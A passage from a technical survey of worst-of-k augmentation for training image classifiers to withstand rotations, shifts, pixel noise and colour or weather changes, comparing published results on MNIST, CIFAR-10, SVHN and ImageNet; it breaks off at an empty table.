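The proof replaces the loss near x by its tangent, so noise z_i changes the loss by the dot product of the gradient and z_i. This change is a sum of independent Gaussians, so it is also Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ times the length of the gradient. The k changes therefore behave like k draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian, however many pixels the image has. The expected value of the largest change is between 0.23 and 1.41 times σ√(log k) times the gradient's length.

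Averaging the loss over the k copies does not produce this penalty, because positive and negative changes cancel, leaving only terms of order σ². A single draw does not produce it either, since c is zero at k = 1. The penalty grows slowly with k. The expected maximum of ten standard Gaussian draws is 1.54 and that of 100 draws is 2.51, so increasing k from 10 to 100 strengthens the penalty by 63%.

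An experiment with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 supports the direction of the result. Gong and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of images for which they could guarantee, with high probability, that no image within a given distance is misclassified. At a distance of 0.25, it was 74% for their method and 60% for plain Gaussian augmentation, and at 2.75 it was 15% and 4%. They chose k from values between 5 and 150, and σ from values up to 1.0, which is too large for the small-σ formula to be reliable.

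The theorem does not directly apply to rotations of up to 30 degrees. Its first step assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the range of the noise, but the loss surfaces that Engstrom and colleagues plotted have many separate peaks. A uniform draw is also bounded, unlike a Gaussian one. Over a small range of angles from −a to a, where the loss is roughly linear with slope g, the worst of k draws raises the loss by |g|a(k − 1)/(k + 1) on average. This is 82% of the largest possible increase at k = 10 and 98% at k = 100. Ten draws are therefore nearly enough on a surface like this, and the reason to use a larger k is to find the peaks that the linear approximation leaves out.

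### Is the true maximum the right goal?

If finite k gives rare failures little weight, that may be a fault or an advantage. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that training against the worst case overcompensates for rare events and lowers natural accuracy. They propose probabilistic robustness, which counts an image as a failure only if more than a chosen share ρ of its perturbations cause failures. For a general loss, they minimize the smallest threshold that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the perturbations.

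Worst-of-k accuracy is a gradual version of this threshold. With ρ = 1%, an image with a failure fraction of 0.5% passes and one with 2% fails. With ten draws, the first image fails with probability 4.9% and the second with probability 18.3%. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) studies a broader class of objectives that depend on the failure fraction. It allows any set of transformations, including rotations, and describes a full worst-case search as possibly too strong and unnatural.

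Robey and colleagues object to two other ways of moving between the average and the maximum loss, a power mean and a soft maximum, because their settings have no clear meaning for robustness. The number of draws, k, has a clearer meaning because it determines the probability of hitting a failure for any given failure fraction. But choosing k does not guarantee that the failure fraction stays below a given ρ.

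The experiments on this choice of objective mostly use pixel noise. Robey and colleagues trained with CVaR and reported that on CIFAR-10 it beat all their baselines by six percentage points on robustness to 99% of the noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later compared 13 training methods on seven datasets in *PRBench* and concluded that ordinary adversarial training usually does better than methods aimed at probabilistic robustness. They also excluded images that the model misclassified before any noise was added, which the earlier code had included in the scoring. The table below shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, a mid-sized network. The third column is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under at least 99% of the noise, and the fourth is that share multiplied by natural accuracy, which gives a share of all test images.

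| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust, of correctly classified images | Robust, of all images | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 3 |
| One random noise draw | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 61 |
| Adversarial, gradient search | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 30 |

Adversarial training is clearly first in the third column but last in the fourth, because its natural accuracy is 10 points lower than that of training with one random draw. The ranking changes again at four times this noise level. Correctly classified images then stay correct under 94.85% of the noise after adversarial training and 70.48% after training with one random draw. Multiplying by natural accuracy gives 79.5% and 66.4%. CVaR does worse than one random draw in all of these comparisons and takes 20 times as long, because it needs many noise samples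 per image.

These results count against CVaR as a training objective for pixel noise, but the benchmark did not include worst-of-k training. Adversarial training's success in the benchmark also relied on a gradient search that works well on pixels. For rotations and shifts, the gradient search of Engstrom and colleagues was hardly better than a single random draw, so there is little reason to expect the same ranking.

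*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) appears to do the opposite of worst-of-k training. It samples noisy copies in a way that favours high losses, then gives each copy a weight that falls exponentially with its loss. For four copies with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7 and a scale factor of 1, the worst copy gets 9% of the weight, compared with 100% in worst-of-k training. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir describe the result as a scaled form of adversarial training that avoids concentrating on extreme cases.

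In their formulas for the exact gradient, the weight divides by the same factor that made high-loss copies more likely, so the two cancel and leave the gradient of the average loss under Gaussian noise. This average is the objective of random augmentation, or worst-of-k with k = 1. The practical algorithm estimates it from a few samples and can behave differently. They report consistent gains in probabilistic robustness, again for pixel noise, but because the exact objective is the average loss, these gains are not evidence for an objective between the average and the maximum.

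## Rotations and translations: what a larger k gains and how far it stays from grid search

Training on the worst of ten random draws instead of a single one raised grid accuracy on all five datasets where Engstrom and colleagues or Yang and colleagues compared the two. Engstrom and colleagues covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each dataset, they used a standard network with its usual training procedure and varied only the transformations it saw in training. They used the usual perturbation set, which allows shifts of up to 24 pixels on ImageNet.

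| Dataset | Training | Natural accuracy | Random accuracy | Grid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random augmentation | 99.53% | 99.35% | 95.79% |
| MNIST | Worst of 10 | 99.48% | 99.37% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of 10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet | Random augmentation | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet | Worst of 10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

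Compared with random augmentation, training on the worst of ten random transformations cut the share of test images that fail somewhere on the grid by 36% on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-10 and 30% on ImageNet. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, most of the gain over ordinary training came from random augmentation. It raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy by 56 points, and the worst of ten added another 10. On ImageNet, random augmentation added only 1.5 points and the worst of ten added 20.

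Engstrom and colleagues also tested the models on grids that only shift or only rotate the image. On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training beat random augmentation by 4.0 points on shifts alone, 5.5 points on rotations alone and 10.3 points on the two combined. The larger gain on the combination fits how random sampling works. A failure that needs a certain angle together with certain shifts takes up a small part of the allowed range of transformations, so a single draw each time training visits an image rarely hits it.

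### Natural accuracy, and an odd result on ImageNet

Worst-of-10 training also gave higher natural accuracy than random augmentation on every dataset except MNIST, where the two were nearly equal. Yang and colleagues found gains of 1.8 points on CIFAR-10, 2.1 on SVHN and 2.2 on CIFAR-100. Engstrom and colleagues found a similar gain of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, but a much larger one of 10.2 points on ImageNet. They do not explain why random augmentation lowered their ImageNet model's natural accuracy by 10 points when worst-of-10 training did not lower it, and they give a single figure per model with no error estimate.

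The randomly augmented model's low natural accuracy on ImageNet exaggerates the benefit of the ten draws, because an image that a model gets wrong without any transformation also counts as a failure on the grid. Of the images that each model labels correctly when untransformed, 50% stay correct across the grid after random augmentation and 69% after worst-of-10 training. If the randomly augmented model matched the other's natural accuracy and still failed on half of these images, its grid accuracy would be about 38%. The gap would then be 15 points instead of 20, still the largest of the three.

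On ImageNet, worst-of-10 training's gain over ordinary training comes almost entirely from rotations. Ordinary training includes random crops and already reaches 60.42% on the grid of shifts, compared with 45.72% for random augmentation and 61.18% for worst-of-10 training. On the grid of rotations, ordinary training reaches 44.98%, random augmentation 47.25% and worst-of-10 training 61.06%.

A theorem by Yang and colleagues offers one reason why training on worst cases need not lower natural accuracy. It assumes that the allowed rotations and shifts never change the probabilities of an image's possible labels, and that the network can represent any classifier that gives the same output for every allowed version of an image. Under these assumptions, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest natural loss. The theorem applies to unlimited data, so natural accuracy may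 still drop in practice. Compared with ordinary training, worst-of-10 training raised natural accuracy by about half a percentage point on SVHN, where the house numbers are naturally tilted, and lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10.

### Training on a wider range than the test

Engstrom and colleagues repeated both kinds of training on a larger box, with rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to about 13% of the image's width. The table gives the resulting models' grid accuracy on the original box.

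| Dataset | Random, 30° | Random, 40° | Worst of 10, 30° | Worst of 10, 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.79% | 96.95% | 97.32% | 97.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.90% | 61.69% | 69.17% | 71.15% |
| ImageNet | 32.90% | 33.86% | 52.76% | 50.23% |

The larger box helped in every case except worst-of-10 training on ImageNet, where it lowered grid accuracy by 2.5 points and natural accuracy by 1.5 points.

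A likely reason for the gains is that a tilt of 30 degrees is at the edge of the smaller box, so the network never trains on larger tilts, whereas the larger box includes tilts on both sides of 30 degrees. The disadvantage is that fewer draws fall within the range used in the test. Each of the three ranges is a third longer, so the original box fills only (3/4)³, or 42%, of the larger one, and on average about four of the ten draws fall inside it. The better coverage of the edges evidently outweighed this on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, perhaps because a network that has to separate 1,000 classes has less capacity to spare for tilts outside the test range, though Engstrom and colleagues did not investigate this.

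Widening the box adds no forward passes. On CIFAR-10 it gained 2.0 points, more than Yang and colleagues gained by increasing the number of draws from 10 to 20.

### From ten draws to twenty

Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-32 networks with k = 1, 10 and 20. They report k = 20 only for training with a consistency penalty, an added loss term that penalizes differences between the predictions for an image and its transformed copy. The KL penalty compares the class probabilities for the two images, and the ALP penalty compares the raw scores used to compute those probabilities. The table shows grid accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, with the standard error in brackets.

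| Dataset and training | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no penalty | 58.29 (0.60) | 71.17 (0.26) | not given |
| CIFAR-10, KL | 73.40 (0.19) | 77.34 (0.19) | 77.52 (0.16) |
| CIFAR-10, ALP | 71.49 (0.30) | 75.90 (0.31) | 76.78 (0.15) |
| CIFAR-10, ALP, mixed batches | 71.97 (0.11) | 75.89 (0.23) | 76.72 (0.21) |
| SVHN, no penalty | 82.60 (0.23) | 90.35 (0.27) | not given |
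| SVHN, KL | 90.69 (0.05) | 92.27 (0.09) | not given |
| SVHN, ALP, mixed batches | 90.48 (0.15) | 92.17 (0.11) | 92.48 (0.05) |
| CIFAR-100, no penalty | 28.53 (0.25) | 38.21 (0.10) | not given |
| CIFAR-100, ALP, mixed batches | not given | 49.30 (0.33) | 49.98 (0.31) |

Two entries in the original tables appear to be misprints. The table that compares values of k lists 73.22% for ALP at k = 1 on CIFAR-10. Another table lists ALP at 71.49% and gives 73.22%, with the same natural accuracy and standard errors, for a model with the KL penalty. The lower figure is almost certainly right for ALP. With a single draw there is nothing to select, so ALP becomes identical to a third penalty in the paper, the squared ℓ2 distance, which also scores 71.49%. With this correction, ALP gains 4.4 points from ten draws instead of 2.7.

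The other misprint is in a CIFAR-100 column, which lists a natural accuracy of 89.82% and a grid accuracy of 78.89% for one ALP model, while the neighbouring models have natural accuracies of about 68%. The same numbers appear elsewhere as a CIFAR-10 result, so the table above omits them. Other tables give the KL result at k = 1 as 73.50%, but the difference is too small to matter.

Without a penalty, raising k from 1 to 10 gained 12.9 points on CIFAR-10, 7.8 on SVHN and 9.7 on CIFAR-100. With a penalty, the gains were about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and less than 2 on SVHN, because the penalty had already removed many of the failures at k = 1.

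Raising k from 10 to 20 gained between 0.2 and 0.9 points in all five comparisons. With KL the gain is 0.18 points with a standard error of 0.25, so it could easily be zero. With ALP on CIFAR-10 it is 0.88 points with a standard error of 0.34, which is probably a real gain. Yang and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns and used k = 10 in most of their experiments.

They chose the strength of each penalty by its grid accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the results of the penalized models. Stronger penalties tend to lower natural accuracy, so if they made this choice separately for each k, it may also explain why natural accuracy with KL rose from 89.34% at k = 1 to 90.83% at k = 10 and fell back to 89.33% at k = 20.

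Yang and colleagues trained each model on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card and plotted the running times in hours. Their text says that k = 20 takes roughly three times more training time, but doesn't name the baseline. k = 1 is a more plausible baseline than k = 10. Going from 10 draws to 20 at most doubles the selection pass and leaves the weight update unchanged, so it can hardly triple the training time. Counting passes gives a factor of 1.8 without a penalty and 1.6 with one. Compared with k = 1, the same count gives a factor of about 4 for training with a penalty, and the actual factor could be lower because a graphics processor often handles large batches of forward passes more efficiently than a simple count reflects.

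### Has anyone trained on the whole grid?

All the grid accuracies above come from testing finished models on the grid. They show how many failures remain after worst-of-k training, but not how many would remain if the program had searched the whole grid at every training step.

Engstrom and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and Barbany Mayor all ruled out training on the grid because it takes too much computation. A literature search found no study that did so, even for a single parameter or very small images.

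The objection that grid search takes too much compute is weak when the grid or the network is small. With a grid of 31 angles and no shifts, training would take about 11 times as long as ordinary training, or 2.6 times as long as worst-of-10 training. Even the full 775-point grid looks manageable on MNIST. Barbany Mayor trained for about 21 epochs on 60,000 images, so searching the grid each time an image is used would take almost a billion forward passes through a small network. At an assumed 100,000 images per second, that is less than three hours.

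Without such an experiment, the evidence is indirect. The small gain from ten draws to twenty suggests that more searching would not help much, but twenty draws are still far fewer than 775. If a failing region fills 1/775 of the box, at least one draw lands in it 1.3% of the time with ten draws, 2.5% with twenty and about 63% with 775. If each of the slightly more than five doublings from 20 to 775 gained as much as the one from 10 to 20, the total gain would be about 1 point with KL and between 4 and 5 points with ALP. This extrapolation is only a guess, and Yang and colleagues' tables have no k = 20 figure for training without a penalty, where the gain from more draws may be larger.

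Engstrom and colleagues expected that a more reliable search for the worst transformation would improve their results further, and their own model leaves plenty of room for improvement. After worst-of-10 training on CIFAR-10, it classified 92.35% of randomly transformed images correctly, but only 69.17% of images correctly at every grid point. It misclassified about 9% of the test images without any transformation, and another 22% only when they were transformed to one or more of the other grid points.

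However, a better search would only remove failures that training had missed. Suppose the images that are wrong in their original position fail at 70% of settings. The other 22% would then fail at about 7% of settings on average. If the training images had failing regions of that size, ten draws would hit them on roughly half of all visits, and each image comes up dozens of times. The program would therefore have found most of these regions and trained on them. This suggests that many of the remaining failures are errors of generalization, where the network handles the transformation on its training images but not on new ones, and training on the grid would do little to fix them.

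*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) reports a clear case of generalization error in CIFAR-10 models trained against small pixel changes as well as rotations and shifts. The models reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but their accuracy on test images under the worse of the two attacks was about 65%. Adding pixel changes makes the problem harder than rotations and shifts alone, so this result does not show how large the generalization error is in worst-of-k training.

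Measuring grid accuracy on the training images would separate the two causes. If it is close to 100%, a better search would find almost no transformations that the model misclassifies. Engstrom and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and Barbany Mayor report grid accuracy only for test images.

### Gradient search in training

Replacing random draws with another search also gives some indication of how much room for improvement is left. Yang and colleagues trained models with a gradient search that starts at a random setting and takes five steps. Each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass. The backward pass can skip the gradients for the weights, so it takes about as much computation as a forward pass, and five steps take about as much as ten random draws. The table compares grid accuracies.

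| Dataset and training | Worst of 10 | Worst of 20 | Gradient, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no penalty | 71.17% | not given | 69.74% |
| SVHN, no penalty | 90.35% | not given | 87.29% |
| CIFAR-100, no penalty | 38.21% | not given | 37.87% |
| CIFAR-10, ALP | 75.90% | 76.78% | 77.80% |
| CIFAR-10, KL | 77.34% | 77.52% | 78.89% |
| SVHN, ALP, mixed batches | 92.17% | 92.48% | 92.42% |
| CIFAR-100, ALP, mixed batches | 49.30% | 49.98% | 52.58% |

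Without a penalty, ten random draws beat gradient search on all three datasets, though the lead on CIFAR-10 may be smaller because a different table gives 70.35% for worst-of-10 training. That table perhaps uses only one of the two batch sizes that Yang and colleagues tried. With a penalty, gradient search beat even twenty draws by 1.0 to 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and matched them on SVHN.

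Training can improve this network beyond the plateau at k = 20. With the KL penalty, twenty draws reach 77.5% and gradient search reaches 78.9%, so at least 1.4 points were still available. A full grid search might not gain the same amount, because the search that finds the most failures does not always train the best model.

### Why a weak attack can be good for training

The same gradient search is a very weak test of robustness. The CIFAR-10 model that Yang and colleagues trained with it, without a penalty, had an accuracy of 91.83% on natural images, 89.87% under gradient search and 69.74% under grid search. Yet training with gradient search raised grid accuracy 11 points above random augmentation. Yang and colleagues point out this discrepancy but do not explain it.

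This is partly because a test runs the search only once per image, and the image counts as robust if the search finds no failure, even if one exists. In training, the search starts from a new random setting each of the roughly 102 times it visits an image, so it covers the box well over a whole run. Training on one image at one angle can also help the network at nearby angles and on other images. The search does not have to find the worst setting each time, as long as the resulting updates also reduce the loss at that setting.

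The gradient steps add something that random augmentation lacks. Yang and colleagues give the step sizes as 0.03 for the shifts and 0.3 for the rotation, which are one hundredth of the limits of 3 pixels and 30 degrees. If the units are pixels and degrees and each step has this length, five steps change the rotation by at most 1.5 degrees and each shift by at most 0.15 pixels. The search then hardly leaves its starting point. For a short uphill move of length η from a setting t, the new loss is roughly

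$$\mathcal{L}(t)+\eta\,\|\nabla_t\mathcal{L}(t)\|.$$

Because the starting points are spread over the whole box, training reduces both the average loss and its average steepness with respect to the angle and shifts. A flatter loss surface is less likely to have narrow peaks between settings that the network gets right. This effect resembles the penalty on steepness that Gong and colleagues derived for the worst of k noisy copies, but it acts on three parameters instead of every pixel. It would explain how such a short search can train a good model and still miss most failures when used for evaluation, but the experiments do not test this explanation.

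For pixel changes, by contrast, Tramèr and Boneh state that training on weak attacks gives no robustness. One danger is gradient masking, where the network learns to make the gradient uninformative instead of becoming robust. When they trained MNIST models against three types of gradient-based pixel attacks, accuracy fell to about 50% once they added attacks that do not use the gradient. Masking does less harm with the three parameters of rotation and translation. If the gradient becomes useless, the search still returns a setting close to its random starting point, so training becomes random augmentation. The grid test does not use gradients, so masking cannot inflate grid accuracy.

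These results weaken one argument for random draws. Engstrom and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Kanbak and colleagues, who fine-tuned models with a different gradient-based search and apparently gained less robustness than worst-of-10 training provides. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to the uneven loss surface, which makes gradients hard to follow. But Yang and colleagues found that five gradient steps performed about as well as ten draws, so the cause may instead be the particular search Kanbak and colleagues used or their limited fine-tuning.

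### Evolution strategies

The evolution strategy that Barbany Mayor used needs no gradient. It draws each new setting from a Gaussian distribution centred on the worst one stored for that image. If the new setting is worse for the classifier, it becomes the new centre and the distribution becomes 1.5 times wider. Otherwise the distribution narrows by about 10%, and after several failures in a row it returns to its original width.

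The table shows his results on MNIST for the usual rotations and shifts, averaged over three models per row.

| Training | Forward passes in the search | Worst-of-10 accuracy | Grid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 10 | 10 | 96.81% | 87.16% |
| Evolution strategy | 10 | 95.97% | 86.24% |
| Evolution strategy | 20 | 96.77% | 87.05% |
| Evolution strategy | 50 | 96.76% | 90.08% |

With 20 passes, the evolution strategy only matched ten independent draws, but with 50 it gained 2.9 points. Barbany Mayor did not train with the worst of 50 random draws, so the gain may come from the extra passes rather than from the strategy. The gain appears only when the models are tested on the grid. On the worst-of-10 test, the 50-pass model does no better than the one trained on ten random draws. He reports a standard deviation of 0.00 across three random seeds for each grid accuracy, which is hard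 to believe for separately trained networks, so there is no usable error estimate.

The evolution strategy is also a weaker test than random draws. An ordinary MNIST model had an accuracy of 37.87% against the strategy after 100 passes, compared with 27.19% against ten random draws and 0.00% against the grid. One reason is that each image appears only once in a test, so the strategy cannot build on settings stored in earlier epochs. His data augmentation results cannot replace a k = 1 baseline, because those models were trained on mirror images instead of random rotations and shifts.

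Random draws clearly beat the evolution strategy once Barbany Mayor added shear and scaling, for six parameters in all. Against the worst of 100 random draws, worst-of-10 training reached 39.58% accuracy. Two of the three models trained with the evolution strategy reached 33.16%, and the average implies that the third reached only about 6%. A more elaborate strategy that also learns how the parameters are related failed. In its main versions, the trained classifiers scored 9.80% even on untransformed digits, about what always guessing the same digit would give.

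The details of training seem to matter more than the choice between these searches. Tramèr and Boneh used the same MNIST network design as Barbany Mayor, and their undefended model also had zero accuracy under a full search over rotations and shifts. After adversarial training on the usual box, their model reached 94.6%, 4.5 points above his best result. The difference in network therefore cannot explain all of the gap between his 87.16% and the 97.32% of Engstrom and colleagues. His short training run, his rule of ranking misclassified copies first, and differences in the search could all contribute.

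### Sampling in proportion to the loss

*Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2022) draws transformations with a probability proportional to their loss instead of taking the worst one. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which keeps one current transformation and repeatedly proposes a new one at random. The algorithm always accepts a proposal with a higher loss. If the loss is lower, it accepts with a probability equal to the new loss divided by the current one. Like worst-of-k, this sampling needs only forward passes and works with transformations that have no gradient.

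Worst-of-k sampling and the Metropolis–Hastings chain behave almost alike when failures are rare and severe. In the earlier example, where an image has a loss of 5 on 5% of the box and 0.1 on the rest, the worst of ten draws is in the high-loss region 40% of the time. With the same ten forward passes, the chain ends there 37% of the time, because it reaches the region equally often and seldom leaves. The difference is larger when the losses are closer together. If the loss is 2 on half of the box and 1 on the other half, the worst of ten draws almost always has a loss of 2, but the chain ends at a loss of 1 about a third of the time.

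Hounie and colleagues argue that a few steps of the chain are enough, since uniformly random augmentation already works well and they want predictions to be only approximately the same across transformations. This is reasonable for their goal of raising accuracy on ordinary test images, but it does not carry over to grid accuracy, which is a stricter measure.

### Larger and newer networks

Changing the network can matter more than changing k. Tramèr and Boneh trained a wide ResNet, a much larger network than ResNet-32, on the usual CIFAR-10 rotations and shifts. Their averages imply an accuracy of about 82.6% under a full search, tested on 1,000 images. Engstrom and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained models without a penalty on the same range of rotations and shifts, and these reached 69% and 71%. The standard error on 1,000 images is about 1.2 points, so chance cannot explain the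 difference. The undefended wide ResNet scored only 5.9%, so size alone gives almost no protection. Differences in training may account for part of the gap.

A specialized architecture can also replace extra draws on some datasets. Yang and colleagues trained G-ResNet44, whose layers have 90-degree rotations and reflections built in. With only random augmentation, it reached 71.64% grid accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as a plain ResNet-32 with worst-of-10 training, and its natural accuracy was 1.3 points higher. On SVHN it reached 84.9%, well below the 90.35% of worst-of-10 training. Without augmentation it reached only 16.85% on CIFAR-10, so it still needed to train on rotated images.

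A literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the comparison of k on current architectures. The closest recent work, *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), changes the architecture instead of the training. It redesigns the vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, so that small shifts affect its output less. On ImageNet, the redesigned network was consistently more accurate than several other vision transformers under worst-case shifts, both those that moved part of the image out of view and those of a fraction of a pixel. These tests do not include rotations, and they do not show how much a vision transformer would gain from ten draws instead of one.

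## Colour, lighting and weather changes

Worst-of-k training can search over colours in the same way as over angles. There is less evidence than for rotations and shifts, because few researchers have varied k for colour changes and several of them select transformations differently.

### Colour changes as parameters

A colour image stores an amount of red, green and blue for each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The HSV colour space describes the same pixel by its hue, which is a position on the colour wheel, its saturation, which is its distance from grey, and its value, which is the largest of the three amounts. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, define four colour changes with one parameter δ each:

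| Change | What happens to each pixel | Setting that changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | Add δ to the hue | 0 |
| Saturation | Multiply the saturation by δ | 1 |
| Brightness | Add δ to red, green and blue | 0 |
| Contrast | Multiply red, green and blue by δ | 1 |

Pixel values outside the allowed range are set to the nearest limit. For a pixel with red 0.8, green 0.4 and blue 0.2, a brightness shift of 0.3 gives (1.0, 0.7, 0.5) and a contrast factor of 1.5 gives (1.0, 0.6, 0.3). Rotating the hue by 120 degrees gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.4), so an orange-brown pixel becomes green.

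Other programs use the same names for slightly different changes. A contrast factor of 0 gives a black image in this definition but a solid grey one in Pillow, a common image library. Multiplying the saturation leaves a grey pixel grey, while adding to it gives the pixel a colour. The definition of a colour perturbation set must therefore include the formula as well as the range. The appropriate range depends on the labels. A purple frog is still a frog, but a large hue shift could make a ripe fruit look unripe.

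### How the loss may vary with colour

The loss may be smoother for colour changes than for rotations. When brightness or contrast changes, each colour value in a pixel changes linearly until it reaches 0 or 1. Over a full turn of the hue, each value rises once and falls once. When an image rotates, different parts of it pass over each pixel, so the pixel's values can rise and fall many times within 30 degrees. If the loss varies as the pixel values do, colour changes should produce fewer isolated peaks, and a gradient search should work better for colour changes than for rotations.

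There is little direct evidence for this. Hsiung and colleagues plotted how the loss on selected images varied with hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation for three networks. The curves were smoother, flatter and lower after adversarial training on all five changes combined with small pixel changes, but they did not compare the colour curves with the rotation curves in the text.

The accuracy figures of Hsiung and colleagues also hint that the loss surface over hue is easy to search with gradient steps. Ten gradient steps over hue alone lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet network from 76.1% to 50.9%, while the 200-step search of Engstrom and colleagues over rotations and shifts left their ImageNet network at 63.12%. However, the two perturbation sets are different, and Hsiung and colleagues give no accuracy for random hue shifts in the same range, so the larger drop could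 instead come from a wide range of hues.

### A random search over hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, searched for colour shifts that fool a classifier while leaving the object recognizable. Their attack converts an image to HSV and then makes up to N = 1,000 attempts, numbered from i = 0:

1. Draw a hue shift uniformly from the whole colour wheel.
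2. Draw a saturation shift uniformly between −i/N and i/N.
3. Add both shifts to every pixel, wrapping the hue around the wheel and cutting off the saturation at 0 and 1. The value stays the same.
4. Run the classifier. If its label differs from the one it gave the original image, return the shifted image and stop.

An attack that samples transformations at random and stops at the first error differs from worst-of-k, which samples k transformations and keeps the one with the highest loss. The attack returns the first image that causes an error, which need not have the highest loss. Stopping early does not affect the measured accuracy, since one error is enough to count against an image.

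Hosseini and Poovendran widened the range of saturation shifts as the attempts proceeded because they wanted natural-looking images. The first attempt changes only the hue, and strong saturation shifts become possible only near the end. Over 1,000 attempts, the search draws saturation shifts near size s about ln(1/s) times as often as a uniform search would, which is 2.3 times as often at s = 0.1 and about a tenth as often at s = 0.9. The formula for the chance of a hit in k draws assumes that every draw comes from the same distribution, so it would need adjusting here.

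They tested three networks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Original test images | After the colour search |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Network trained against small pixel changes | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, trained on original and randomly colour-shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% |

A single random hue shift fooled the ordinary network on a little over 14% of images, so most of the drop in accuracy to 5.7% came from the later attempts. Hosseini and Poovendran also looked for shifts that produced one particular wrong label, and succeeded 35.4% of the time. Since each image had nine possible wrong labels, different colour shifts could push an average image into about three of them.

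The third network used random augmentation with the full range of hue and saturation shifts, which alone raised accuracy under the search by 63 points. Hosseini and Poovendran did not train on the worst of several draws, so their results don't show how many of the remaining failures a larger k would remove.

Training against small pixel changes gave almost no protection against colour shifts. The same holds on ImageNet, where a pixel-robust network from Hsiung and colleagues kept 61% of its natural accuracy under the hue search, compared with 67% for the ordinary network. Their own training, which used gradient steps on colour, rotation and pixel changes, raised the share to 85%. But the resulting network's natural accuracy was only 60.0%, so its accuracy under the hue search was 51.0%, about the same as the ordinary network's 50.9%.

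Robustness to one set of colours may not extend to another. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The networks became robust to patterns with new shapes, but not to patterns in new colours. This is a reason to make the perturbation set cover all the colours expected in use.

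### Learning a model of snow or darkness

No short formula turns a photograph of a sunny street into one of the same street in snow. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) proposes a way to train on such changes also. It represents any change as a function G(x, δ), which takes an image x and a list of parameters δ and returns the altered image. The training objective is the usual min-max problem with G as the transformation.

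Sometimes G is known. For MNIST digits on a coloured background, G replaces every dark pixel with a colour given by three numbers. For snow, haze or a change of lighting, Robey and colleagues learn G from two collections of images, A without the change and B with it. The collections need no labels and no pairs showing the same scene twice. Learning means finding the weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ d\big(P_B,\ G_\theta\#(P_A\times P_\Delta)\big).$$

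Here P_B is the distribution of images in B. The second term is the distribution of G's outputs on random images from A with random parameters, and d measures how far apart the two distributions are. In practice, Robey and colleagues used MUNIT, an existing image-translation network. It separates an image's content from a short code for its style, so drawing a new code gives the same scene with a different amount of snow. The code has two numbers for small images such as those in SVHN and eight for larger ones.

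Unlike an angle, the numbers in these codes have no units, so a box around the codes does not correspond to a stated depth of snow. The failure fraction also depends on how the network happened to arrange its codes. The quality of G affects the robustness of the trained classifier. Robey and colleagues saved MUNIT at eight points between 10 and 4,000 training steps and trained classifiers with each version. The earliest version produced noise, and its classifier was about as accurate as one trained ordinarily. Later versions gave more robust classifiers.

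### Three ways to train with G

Robey and colleagues propose three algorithms, each with a number k. All three also train on the original image, with a weight λ.

- Model-based Robust Training (MRT-k) makes k random draws and trains on the worst.
- Model-based Adversarial Training (MAT-k) takes k gradient steps through G to increase the loss and trains on the result.
- Model-based Data Augmentation (MDA-k) makes k random draws and trains on all of them.

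MRT resembles worst-of-k training with mixed batches, but its pseudocode selects the worst of k batches, while the text describes choosing the worst draw for each image. In each of k rounds, the pseudocode draws one setting per image and adds up the losses over the whole batch. It then keeps the settings from the round with the highest total, even though some images may have had their highest loss in other rounds.

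Choosing the worst of k batches is a much weaker selection than choosing the worst of k draws for each image. If an image's loss follows a bell curve over the settings, the worst of ten draws lies about 1.5 standard deviations above its average. Summing the losses of 64 images cancels most of the variation, so the worst of ten batches is only about 0.19 standard deviations per image above average. A program that follows the pseudocode therefore comes close to random augmentation. Robey's thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) gives the same pseudocode and uses batches of 64. It draws the codes from a Gaussian distribution rather than a box, so a larger k also reaches more extreme codes.

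If r = 2 and only passes through the classifier are counted, MDA with ten draws slows training by a factor of 11, about twice as much as MRT. But both methods also run G ten times per image. If G is a large network and the classifier is small, running G takes most of the computation, and MRT loses much of its advantage.

### What changing k did

Robey and colleagues varied k in one experiment, which used SVHN and a learned transformation from dark to bright images. The table gives accuracy on bright test images.

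| k | MRT | MDA | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
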